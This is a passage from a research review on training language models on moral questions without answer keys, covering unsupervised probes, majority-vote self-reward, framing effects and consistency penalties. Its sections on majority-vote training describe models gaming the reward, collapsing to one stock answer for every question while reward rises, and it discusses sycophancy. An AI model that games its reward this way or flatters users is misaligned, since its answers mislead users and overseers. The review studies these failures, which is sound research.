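The tests so far mostly used questions where truth, or agreed opinion, was already prominent in the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets where something else might be more prominent. They tested contrast-consistent search, several other probes, and bootstrapping, which feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. They did not test ICM, but Shrivastava and colleagues had found that bootstrapping's labels are often about as accurate as ICM's.

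One dataset, LIAR, contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each has a label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. Even with a prompt about factual correctness, nearly every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The only exceptions were certain combinations of many probes.

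Another dataset mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and the political claims scores in the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½ × (variance of the maths scores) / (variance of all the scores)

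This is close to 100% if all the political claims get the same middling score, and 50% if the two kinds of claim have the same distribution of scores. Every unsupervised method scored below 60%, including some that were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Canavan and colleagues add in their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some other methods had only learned to tell maths from politics.

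These results are the most relevant to philosophy, since disputed moral claims resemble disputed political claims more than they resemble maths problems. They come from Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are far behind the best current models. A stronger model might represent factual correctness more prominently, but it might also do the same for political leaning, so greater ability would not necessarily solve the problem.

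Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. They could see that the LIAR labels followed politics because they had the correct labels for comparison. A developer who applied the same methods to open moral questions would get confident, consistent verdicts, but no indication of whether they followed moral truth, political leaning or writing style.

### Two partial remedies

They tried two remedies, separately and together. The first was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least one had found the truth. The second was to add training on an easy task with known answers, judging which of two numbers is larger, so that the model would learn what kind of feature to look for.

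Both remedies helped in some cases but not reliably. Some combinations of probes tracked factual correctness on LIAR, as the researchers wanted. But on a dataset of news comments, they still tended to track whether a comment was toxic when the prompt asked whether it was sexually explicit. In another test, the prompt for each maths problem included the answer a professor believed, which was right only by chance, and most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed repairing contrast-consistent search by adjusting the activations separately within clusters to remove distracting features. Canavan and colleagues found that this made little difference to the professor problem.

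Easy examples may be the more promising remedy for philosophy. A developer could train a model on moral claims that almost everybody accepts, such as that torturing someone for fun is wrong, and then apply it to disputed ones. With a suitable mix of examples, the model could learn to ignore political leaning or style, but not to tell moral truth from common opinion, because both give the same label on those examples. For factual questions, a developer can separate the two by adding popular misconceptions like those in TruthfulQA. To do the same for moral questions, somebody would first have to judge which popular moral views are mistaken.

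## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Internal coherence maximization finishes labelling its claims before any training starts. Majority-vote reward, by contrast, produces new labels at every step, from a model that the earlier labels have already changed. The model answers each question many times, and a program takes the most common final answer as correct. Each attempt then gets the reward

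r = 1 if its final answer matches the most common one, and 0 if not

Training makes answers that match the model's majority answer more likely, and the cycle repeats with new questions. The only difference from ordinary training on maths problems is that the majority answer replaces the answer key.

### Early gains, then one answer to everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, for agreeing with itself. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 attempts at each. They trained the model separately on three sets of problems and tested each resulting model on competition problems from outside those sets. With each set, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. With two of the sets, it did about as well as a copy trained on the correct answers.

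On DAPO, the hardest problem set, accuracy at first rose as quickly as it did for the copy trained on correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that copy eventually reached. By then the model had seen at most 9,600 of the set's 17,398 problems, so the decline began before one full pass through the set. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward rose sharply. The model had started to write a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

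A less specialised model collapsed in a similar way. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used majority vote to train Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science questions. The model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output that maximised agreement.

A model can also keep reasoning correctly and still give the wrong answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Co-rewarding* from a model they trained on mathematics by majority vote. The problem asks for m + n, where m/n is 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) in lowest terms. The model correctly works out that the fraction is 109/33 and that 109 + 33 = 142, but in the next sentence it gives m + n as 0.

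### Why the collapse is an optimum

With many attempts, the average reward on a problem is close to the share of attempts that give the most common answer. A model that solves every problem every time gets the maximum reward of 1, and so does a model that always answers 0. A model that is right 60% of the time, and whose wrong answers vary, gets about 0.6. It can raise its reward by learning to solve the problem reliably or by learning to always answer 0, which requires no mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that this is why their model collapsed sooner on harder problems.

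He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how the majority answer takes over. If training fully optimised the reward in each round, then

new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the previous round's model. With β at 0.91 the factor is about 3, so a majority answer that starts at 60% goes to 82%, 93% and 98% in three rounds. Real updates only go part of the way. But He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 100%, whether or not it is correct.

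The penalty is more effective if it measures drift from a fixed early version of the model. According to *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, repeated optimisation then gives the same result as the first round. In the example, the majority answer would stay at 82%. A correct minority answer would still become less likely, but it wouldn't disappear.

*Co-RL* (2026) proves that 50% is the tipping point when there are only two possible answers. Suppose that in 45% of its attempts, a model says one may push the man off the footbridge. Majority-vote training will tend to move it towards never saying so, while a model that starts at 55% will tend to move towards always saying so.

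He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 maths problems one at a time, using a related reward for confident answers. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. They then tuned five similar rewards in longer runs on DAPO, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. With the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

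### Why wrong votes can still teach

Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority vote can double its accuracy on problems it never trained on, which is puzzling if the vote only strengthens existing preferences. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives the best explanation so far. Each training step adds up the adjustments suggested by many questions and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. At practical batch sizes, a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. One wrong label therefore does little harm, but many can be harmful if they push the parameters in the same direction.

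Suppose a training step uses 256 questions and 64 of them have wrong labels, each of which adds an error of length 1. The sum of these errors has a length of about √64, or 8, if they point in unrelated directions, and 64 if they all point the same way. The adjustments from correct labels share a direction because much of what helps with one maths problem helps with others, so in a large batch they outweigh scattered errors.

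Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of the majority-vote update with that of the update from correct answers, in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. After they corrected for sampling noise, it was 1 within the margin of error for all five. They then corrupted the correct scores for one of the models, either at random or by a shared rule that reversed the scores of the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers:

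| Reward | Answers with the wrong score | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct scores, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct scores, some reversed by the rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct scores, more reversed by the rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |

(Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.) Systematic errors ruined the direction, but the same number of random errors did it no harm.

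They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote for 20 steps. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. Afterwards it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would have corrected, so the model did learn from the training. It learned more when trained with correct answers. On all 500 test problems, the accuracy of a vote among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with correct answers.

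The run covered only 5,120 problems, fewer than Shafayat and colleagues' model saw before its peak, so it doesn't show that the errors stay scattered. Once 0 is the majority answer to many questions, the wrong labels all reward answering 0. Errors can therefore be scattered early in training and the model can still collapse later. Wilson and colleagues themselves expect majority vote to fail where many questions share an error, as with popular misconceptions.

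### Putting off the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues kept the correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and stopped when the model's accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step. They also tried training on only the easiest third of the problems, which they identified without an answer key by how often the model gave the same answer. The model then kept improving through three passes over these problems and did about as well as one trained on correct answers to the whole set.

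Another remedy is to take the labels from a model that the training doesn't change. When Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority answers throughout, training was stable and about as effective. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model gave far less of the useful update than fresh labels did.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried a compromise, a "teacher" copy that supplies the labels and follows the trained model slowly, moving between 1% and 0.01% of the way towards it at each step. In a separate method, they reworded every question and used the majority answer to each version as the label for the other. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on three maths tests after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems:

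| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 26.2% | 21.1% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% |
| Agreement across rewordings | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Slow teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% |
| Correct answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% |

Rewarding agreement across rewordings was stable on an easier training set but still collapsed on DAPO. A model that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to every rewording, so it still earns the reward. The slow teacher stayed stable on both sets, but its runs lasted about 300 steps of 128 problems, fewer than three passes through the data, so it could still collapse later.

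Other researchers have changed the reward. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) favour attempts whose intermediate steps make their final answer more likely than rival answers. This should count against a model that reasons to 142 and writes 0. A small Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on the MATH test, compared with 51.8% when trained on correct answers. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give less weight to questions on which the attempts have become nearly unanimous. Together with a better voting rule, this raised average accuracy on three tests only from 51.6% to 53.3%.

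A model's earlier training may matter more than any of these adjustments. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, majority vote produced lasting gains only in models that already had extra training on mathematics. A small Llama model could also benefit, but only after training on examples of worked reasoning, and it gained much more if it had also been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

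On moral questions, early stopping would have to rely on warning signs that don't require an answer key, such as the sudden jumps in reward and in drift that Shafayat and colleagues saw when their model collapsed. These signs might reveal that a model gives one stock answer to everything, but they probably wouldn't reveal that it was gradually becoming certain of a mistaken view about the footbridge case.

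### Two kinds of error

Statisticians divide error into bias, which is the same mistake every time, and variance, which is different mistakes at different times:

average squared error = bias² + variance

For a yes-or-no question, count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model is right in a share p of its attempts, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). Majority-vote training that runs to the end has these effects:

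| | Bias² | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, before | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| The same model, after | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 40% of the time, before | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| The same model, after | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer, variance disappears whether that answer is right or wrong, because the reward penalises only disagreement between attempts. Bias also disappears if the majority answer is right, but becomes as large as possible if it is wrong.

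In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how bias and variance change as models grow. They define "incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. On easy general-knowledge questions, this share fell as models of the Qwen3 family got larger. On the hardest questions it tended to rise because the larger models had reduced their bias faster than their variance, though the trend was noisy. It also rose in every model tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on questions that took longer reasoning. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias didn't change.

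This is fairly encouraging for majority vote, which can remove scattered errors, because strong models may make many such errors on hard problems. But Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only where they knew the right answer. For open-ended questions about AI safety, they could report only how much the answers varied, and variation is also all that could be measured in the footbridge case.

### Do philosophical errors scatter?

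Lewis's argument about the witnesses depended on there being many ways to be wrong, as there are in arithmetic. If a model gets a sum right in 40% of its attempts and divides the rest equally among six wrong numbers, each wrong number gets 10%, so the right answer wins the vote. A yes-or-no question, such as whether one may push, has only one wrong answer, so if the model is right 40% of the time, the right answer will lose the vote, even though the model's reasoning is no worse.

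Errors can cluster even on questions with four options and a known answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), two small models answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Taking the majority answer raised overall accuracy by three or four percentage points, but lowered it on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Where the attempts agreed most, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time for the first model and 28.6% for the second. Both models are old and weak, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

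The available evidence suggests that models' answers to moral questions vary little between attempts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models the same Reddit dilemmas repeatedly, the verdicts differed only 4–13% of the time. If two attempts at a yes-or-no question disagree 10% of the time, the variance is 0.05. So if such a model were wrong about a third of these dilemmas, variance would account for about 15% of its error and bias for the rest.

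Moral errors are also likely to be correlated across questions. Someone who wrongly accepts that one should minimise deaths will misjudge the footbridge case, the surgeon case and every other case where that principle gives the wrong verdict. Wrongly rejecting the principle would also lead to related errors across cases. These mistakes resemble the scores that Wilson and colleagues reversed according to a rule, and adding more moral questions would not cancel them out. No one seems to have measured this for moral questions.

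Some philosophical mistakes probably differ from one attempt to the next. For example, a model may lose track of a premise in a long argument or misapply a principle to a complicated case. Majority vote could reduce these mistakes if a developer used it only for questions like "What does this principle imply about this case?" and not for questions about whether the principle is true. People can check the answers to many questions of the first kind, so the developer could also tell when to stop training.

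## Does giving the same verdict under every wording mean judging better?

Reframing invariance is more demanding than giving the same answer each time one question is repeated, and it seems closer to good judgment. Someone who approves of an act described as "saving five" but disapproves of the same act described as "killing one" must be wrong at least once, and we can tell this without knowing which verdict is correct.

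### Why wording effects look like errors

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used such effects to argue against relying on moral intuitions alone. Demaree-Cotton (2014) sets out his argument in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* On this argument, intuitions need support from other beliefs if people form them in circumstances that make them unreliable and ought to know this. Many moral intuitions depend on framing, which makes them unreliable, and people ought to know that. So in those circumstances, the intuition that one may divert the trolley does not by itself justify believing that one may.

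Philosophical training doesn't seem to protect people from these effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found that the order of the cases affected all of them to a similar degree. It even affected which principles the philosophers accepted. According to figures that Demaree-Cotton tabulates, 62% of the philosophers who read the side-effect cases first agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who read the other cases first. Everyone had read the same cases by then, so the second group hadn't missed any information.

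Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection helps in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), the follow-up that Knight discusses. They made participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions and descriptions of the case, but this did not help. Later studies have confirmed the findings on order, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous.

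### How many verdicts depend on the frame?

Demaree-Cotton replies that a framing effect can be real but too small to make intuitions unreliable. If 90% of people call an act right in one frame and 20% do in another, about 70% would change their verdict with the frame. In the experiments she reviews, the average is only about 20%. She is inclined to think that a judgment with an 80% chance of staying the same when the frame changes has at least some initial justification, which later evidence could overturn.

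The 20% figure may be too low. Most of these experiments showed each frame to a different group of people, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that this design can't accurately measure the size of the effects. Suppose a new wording would lead 30 people in 100 to switch from "right" to "wrong" and 10 others to switch the opposite way. Comparing groups would show a difference of only 20 points, even though the wording changes 40 people's verdicts. Real questions may also contain several frames at once, and Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how these combine.

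A more important problem for training is that verdicts can stay the same under reframing and still be wrong. In one experiment she lists, 94% of participants found diverting the trolley acceptable if they judged it before the footbridge case, and 78% if they judged it afterwards. The average error rate was therefore 14% if diverting is acceptable and 86% if it isn't. The order effect alone shows only that the error rate was at least 8%.

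The same experiment found no significant order effect for the footbridge case. Pushing was acceptable to 46% of participants in one order and 48% in the other. If there is a truth about whether pushing is acceptable, roughly half the participants were wrong, even though this was the more stable of the two judgments.

### Wording effects in language models

Language models show some human framing effects and some of their own. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. In one study, the researchers compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models had a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias the researchers did not find in people. 404 Media, a technology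 news site, gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model with this bias answers "no" both when asked if you should leave the call to help and when asked if you should stay on it. The researchers found some evidence that both biases come from the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' moral judgments, and concluded that some earlier findings about those judgments do not hold up. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it remains unsettled whether order and wording generally affect models more than they affect people.

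Newer models have not outgrown the problem, as Huang's tests showed, though Claude Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned at maximum length. Huang also describes another way in which a model can look more robust than it is. In his formula, the probability that a model favours an option under two opposite forms of the question is

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Here θ is how strongly the model favours the option, from −1 to 1, and m is how far the form of the question pushes it. A small s means that the model is decisive, so that it nearly always picks the option it favours even slightly. The table uses invented numbers, with m at 0.1 throughout:

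| | Clear preference (θ = 0.3) | Near tie (θ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant model (s = 0.4) | 73% and 62% | 59% and 47% |
| Decisive model (s = 0.05) | 100% and 98% | 95% and 27% |

The form of the question biases both models equally strongly. The decisive model will seem almost unaffected if a test contains only dilemmas on which the models have clear preferences, but it usually reverses its verdict on a close dilemma.

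### Better arguments, steadier verdicts, no better judgment

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether rewarding a model for good moral arguments would improve its moral judgments. They used the 156 logic-checked dilemmas they had taken from novels by Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky. They trained Gemma-4 4B to resolve each dilemma within each of five ethical frameworks, including Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and care ethics. This made 780 tasks, none with an answer key.

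For each task, the model wrote eight answers and compared every pair twice, reversing their order the second time, for 56 comparisons in all. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. A statistical formula turned the results into a score for each answer, with a deduction for length, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The untrained model was also tested on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. When it preferred the same argument in both orders, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time.

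The researchers then tested the trained model on three sets of questions it had not seen in training:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

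The first row comes from 680 dilemmas without an obvious answer. The next three come from 1,391 posts by people asking for advice. To measure siding with the storyteller, the researchers also gave the model each conflict as the other party might tell it, and counted how often it took the narrator's side both times. Each of the 709 fables has one reference moral, which the model had to pick from five options.

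Training had changed the model's style, so that it used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the easiest available premise, which is the one the user supplied. They conclude that a model can become more consistent under reordering without becoming a better judge.

The evidence supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that the model's judgment got worse. The fable result is the only one scored against a correct answer, and finding the moral of a story is partly a test of reading. Siding with both narrators is a failure of reframing invariance, since the two people in a quarrel can't both be the one in the right. So the study partly shows that a model can gain one kind of invariance without gaining another. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) makes this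 less surprising. It tested another Gemma 4 model on questions unrelated to morality and found that the way a source was framed affected the model's answers about four times as strongly as the order of presentation.

Some of the improvement under reordering may also have been superficial. Part of the original 14.3% flip rate was probably ordinary variation between attempts, which would shrink if the model became more decisive. Putting four randomly chosen examples in the prompt cut flips to 4.3% without any training, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of posts. Four carefully selected examples reduced siding with both narrators to 26.8%, but the model still accepted the user's framing 29.0% of the time.

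The model also did not become steadier at judging arguments. When it compared arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before. Two variants of the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also adjusted the model's private reasoning, reduced verdict flips about as much as the main version, but both led the model to side with the narrator more often.

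All these results come from one small model, which the researchers trained once in each variant. The same model also scored whether answers accepted the user's framing. A larger model from the same family scored far more of those answers as accepting it, 54.3% before training and 58.6% after, though the change was in the same direction. Most importantly, the researchers rewarded the quality of arguments, and the steadier verdicts were a side effect, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a developer rewarded invariance itself.

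### Training a model to ignore a cue

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained invariance directly. One of their targets was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. They first asked the model a plain multiple-choice question and recorded its response. They then added a sentence in which the user favours a wrong answer, and trained the model to respond just as it had to the plain question. The table shows how often each model resisted the wrong suggestion on new questions, and how accurate it was without any suggestion:

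| Model | Resists the suggestion | Accuracy on plain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

This is progress, because a model that resists bad suggestions is more useful. The training also needed no correct answers, although the researchers needed them to identify which suggestions were wrong. Accuracy on the plain questions hardly changed because the method only teaches a model to keep the answers it already gives to those questions when a cue is added. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model behaves well without the extra cue. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much, and that people still have to choose the plain questions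 and the cues.

Those conditions are easy to meet in a quiz, where the question is complete without the user's opinion and the model answers better without it. In the trolley problem, it is unclear which wording is the plain one. Suppose a model approves of diverting the trolley 90% of the time when the question mentions saving five, and 40% of the time when it mentions killing one. A developer will train the model to approve 90% of the time under both wordings if they treat the first as plain, or 40% if they treat the second as plain. Either model would be perfectly invariant, and we couldn't tell from the training which one judges better. A wording that mentions both the five and the one seems fairer, but its writer still has to choose whether to call the one person's death a killing or something milder.

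### When a new description reveals a reason

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, however, argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that responding to how a choice is framed can be rational. He thinks researchers have paid too much attention to easy cases, in which people change their choice without noticing that the two descriptions are equivalent. In a review of the book, Ivanković (2022) describes its thesis as the claim that sensitivity to frames is often compatible with rationality and may even be required by it.

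One of Bermúdez's examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet cannot sail for Troy until he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. He would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Each description of the act draws attention to reasons that the other makes hard to see, and Bermúdez holds that someone who wants to do justice to a complicated situation has to be sensitive to both.

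Bermúdez thinks that in the hardest cases no larger frame can absorb the others, so Agamemnon could not simply put all the reasons into one description and then decide. Even if Bermúdez is wrong, a person has to respond to each frame to find out what the larger one should contain. For example, the words "killing one" can remind someone that the person on the side track also has a claim not to die, and it would be a mistake to forget that claim once the question mentions the five.

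A reward for invariance can't distinguish a model that has weighed both descriptions from one that has stopped responding to either, because both give the same verdict every time. Training may even produce the second more easily, since the model only has to learn to ignore a certain kind of word. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes the related point that before removing biases from a model, someone has to decide which ones are worth keeping.

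### You or John at the switch

In *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008) gave participants a trolley case and varied only who stands at the switch. When the person was "you", 65% of participants said it was permissible to kill one to save five, compared with 90% when it was "John".

Sinnott-Armstrong counts this as a framing effect. On his view, who is at the switch makes no moral difference, so at least a quarter of the participants would have changed their verdict for no good reason. Demaree-Cotton is highly sceptical of this. Participants know a great deal about themselves that they don't know about John, such as what their motives would be, whether they could carry out the act, and how they would live with it afterwards. Some of this could matter morally. If so, the participants were answering two different questions, and 65% and 90% could both be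 reasonable results.

The dispute depends partly on what "permissible" covers. If motives affect how much we should blame a person but not whether the act is allowed, Demaree-Cotton's differences would matter less, and Sinnott-Armstrong would be nearer the truth. Someone else might think that people may hold themselves to a stricter standard than they hold others to. These are ethical positions, and we can't decide between them by counting how often verdicts change.

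For a language model, the pair is harder still, because "you" may refer to the model. A developer could reasonably want an AI system to refuse to kill one person to save five, while allowing that a human bystander may do so. The system might be easier to deceive about the facts, or people might not have authorised it to make such decisions. A model that answers "no" for itself and "yes" for John would then draw the distinction the developer wanted, and an invariance reward that treated the two questions as equivalent would train the model to stop drawing it.

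Rewarding invariance is much safer when the only change is the order of two options or the letters that label them, because hardly anyone thinks these affect what is right. A developer could leave a disputed pair of wordings, such as "you" and "John", out of the reward and ask the model to explain why its verdicts differ. People could then assess the explanation, although they would have to use their own moral views.

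## When is it rational to keep an inconsistency, and what should a penalty do about it?

A model that gives different verdicts for "you" and "John" is consistent if it can point to a relevant difference between them. But sometimes a person's beliefs really can't all be true, and it still seems reasonable to keep them all.

### The preface and the lottery

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes, and writes in the preface, that this one contains at least one mistake. Each of these beliefs is well supported, yet they can't all be true, and the author knows it. In Makinson's philosophical version, someone who claims that all their present philosophical views are correct seems rash, while someone who expects some to turn out wrong is "simply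 being sensible and honest".

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, has a similar structure. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose. But together these 1,000 beliefs contradict the belief that one ticket will win. Many philosophers reply that people should believe only that a ticket is very likely to lose, perhaps because the evidence is purely statistical. That reply is less convincing for the preface paradox, because the author has researched each statement separately.

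Suppose a philosopher holds fifty independent claims, each with a credence of 0.9. The chance that all of them are true is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. She should therefore be 99.5% confident that at least one is false, and she should expect about five to be.

If she drops one claim, her beliefs become consistent. But the 49 claims she keeps, together with her belief that at least one of the fifty is false, imply that the dropped claim is false, although she is 90% confident that it is true. To have a better than even chance of being right about everything, she could keep only six of the fifty claims.

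The calculation assumes that the claims are independent. If all fifty were verdicts that were either all true or all false, depending on one principle, the chance that they were all true would be 90%. She would then have little reason to write the preface, but she should still expect five false claims on average, because there would be a 10% chance that all fifty were false. A coherence reward that led a model to derive every verdict from one principle could therefore remove the problem of the preface without making the average verdict more accurate.

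Makinson's tentative solution is to distinguish the rationality of each belief from the rationality of the whole set. The example shows that each of the author's beliefs is rational, but not that the set is. He admits the unwelcome consequence that the author must change some beliefs to have a rational set. His later paper *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) treats the possibility of rational inconsistent belief as one of the lessons of the two paradoxes and proposes criteria for when to retain an inconsistent set.

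### Moving the requirement to credences

Some philosophers hold that rational beliefs must be consistent and must include whatever follows from them. David Christensen's 2004 book shows how strange the results can be. *Putting Logic in its Place*, Talbott's (2005) review of the book, recounts one of its examples. A historian believes that every earlier book in his field contained errors, and that two colleagues, who are more careful than he is, have made errors in their new books. Yet he believes every statement in his own new book, so under this view he would have to believe that it is free of errors. Christensen then imagines a large cash prize for any book in which nobody finds an error within a year. The historian would have to expect to win it, and he might turn down a good deal on a used car because he would expect to be able to afford a much better one soon.

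Christensen concludes that logic constrains credences and not outright beliefs. A credence of 0.9 in each of fifty claims and 0.005 in all of them together obeys the laws of probability, so the philosopher has nothing to correct. Logic still requires that if one claim implies another, her credence in the second be at least as high as her credence in the first.

Talbott objects that human fallibility is a problem for this requirement too. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that even people trained in statistics have credences that break the laws of probability. A psychologist who accepted this evidence but insisted that his own credences were perfectly coherent would be as overconfident as the historian.

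Perfect coherence also requires certainty about every logical truth, including unproved ones. A colleague found an error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Talbott thinks that when Wiles presented his second proof, it was rational for him to be less confident in the theorem than in the proof's premises, which strict coherence forbids.

He mentions a more modest requirement, under which credences need to respect only short, simple deductions. This would suit a training penalty well, since a developer can hardly penalise a model for missing a consequence that no available checker can derive.

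Another response is that belief requires certainty. Siscoe's *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes* explains that this blocks both paradoxes, because nobody should be certain that a given ticket will lose or that every claim in a long book is true. But people are certain of very little, so they could rationally believe very little. A model trained to this standard would have hardly any philosophical views to make consistent.

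### A requirement weaker than consistency

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson keep a requirement on outright beliefs but make it weaker than consistency. A set of beliefs is consistent if there is some possible situation in which it contains no errors. Their requirement is only that no alternative set is at least as accurate in every possible situation and more accurate in some. Fitelson explains in *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)* that people meet this requirement if their beliefs are consistent, or if each belief is more likely than not according to some probability function based on the evidence. The philosopher with fifty claims and a preface meets it in the second way.

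Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, imagines someone who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. She gains R points for each true belief and loses W for each false one. The expected value of believing a claim with credence p is

pR − (1 − p)W

Having no opinion scores 0, so believing a claim is worthwhile if its probability of being true, p, is greater than W/(R + W). If a true belief gains 1 point (R = 1) and a false one loses 2 (W = 2), each of the philosopher's fifty claims has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. She expects 35 points in total, although she is almost certain to lose some for errors.

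This way of scoring also shows why some inconsistencies are worse than others. In an inconsistent set of n beliefs, at most n − 1 are true, so the best possible score is (n − 1)R − W. If that is negative, having no opinion on any of the claims would be better whatever the truth turned out to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument therefore covers larger sets only if errors matter much more than truths:

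| Inconsistent beliefs | Certain to do worse than having no opinion if W is more than |
|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 1 × R |
| The four trolley claims | 3 × R |
| The fifty claims and the preface | 50 × R |

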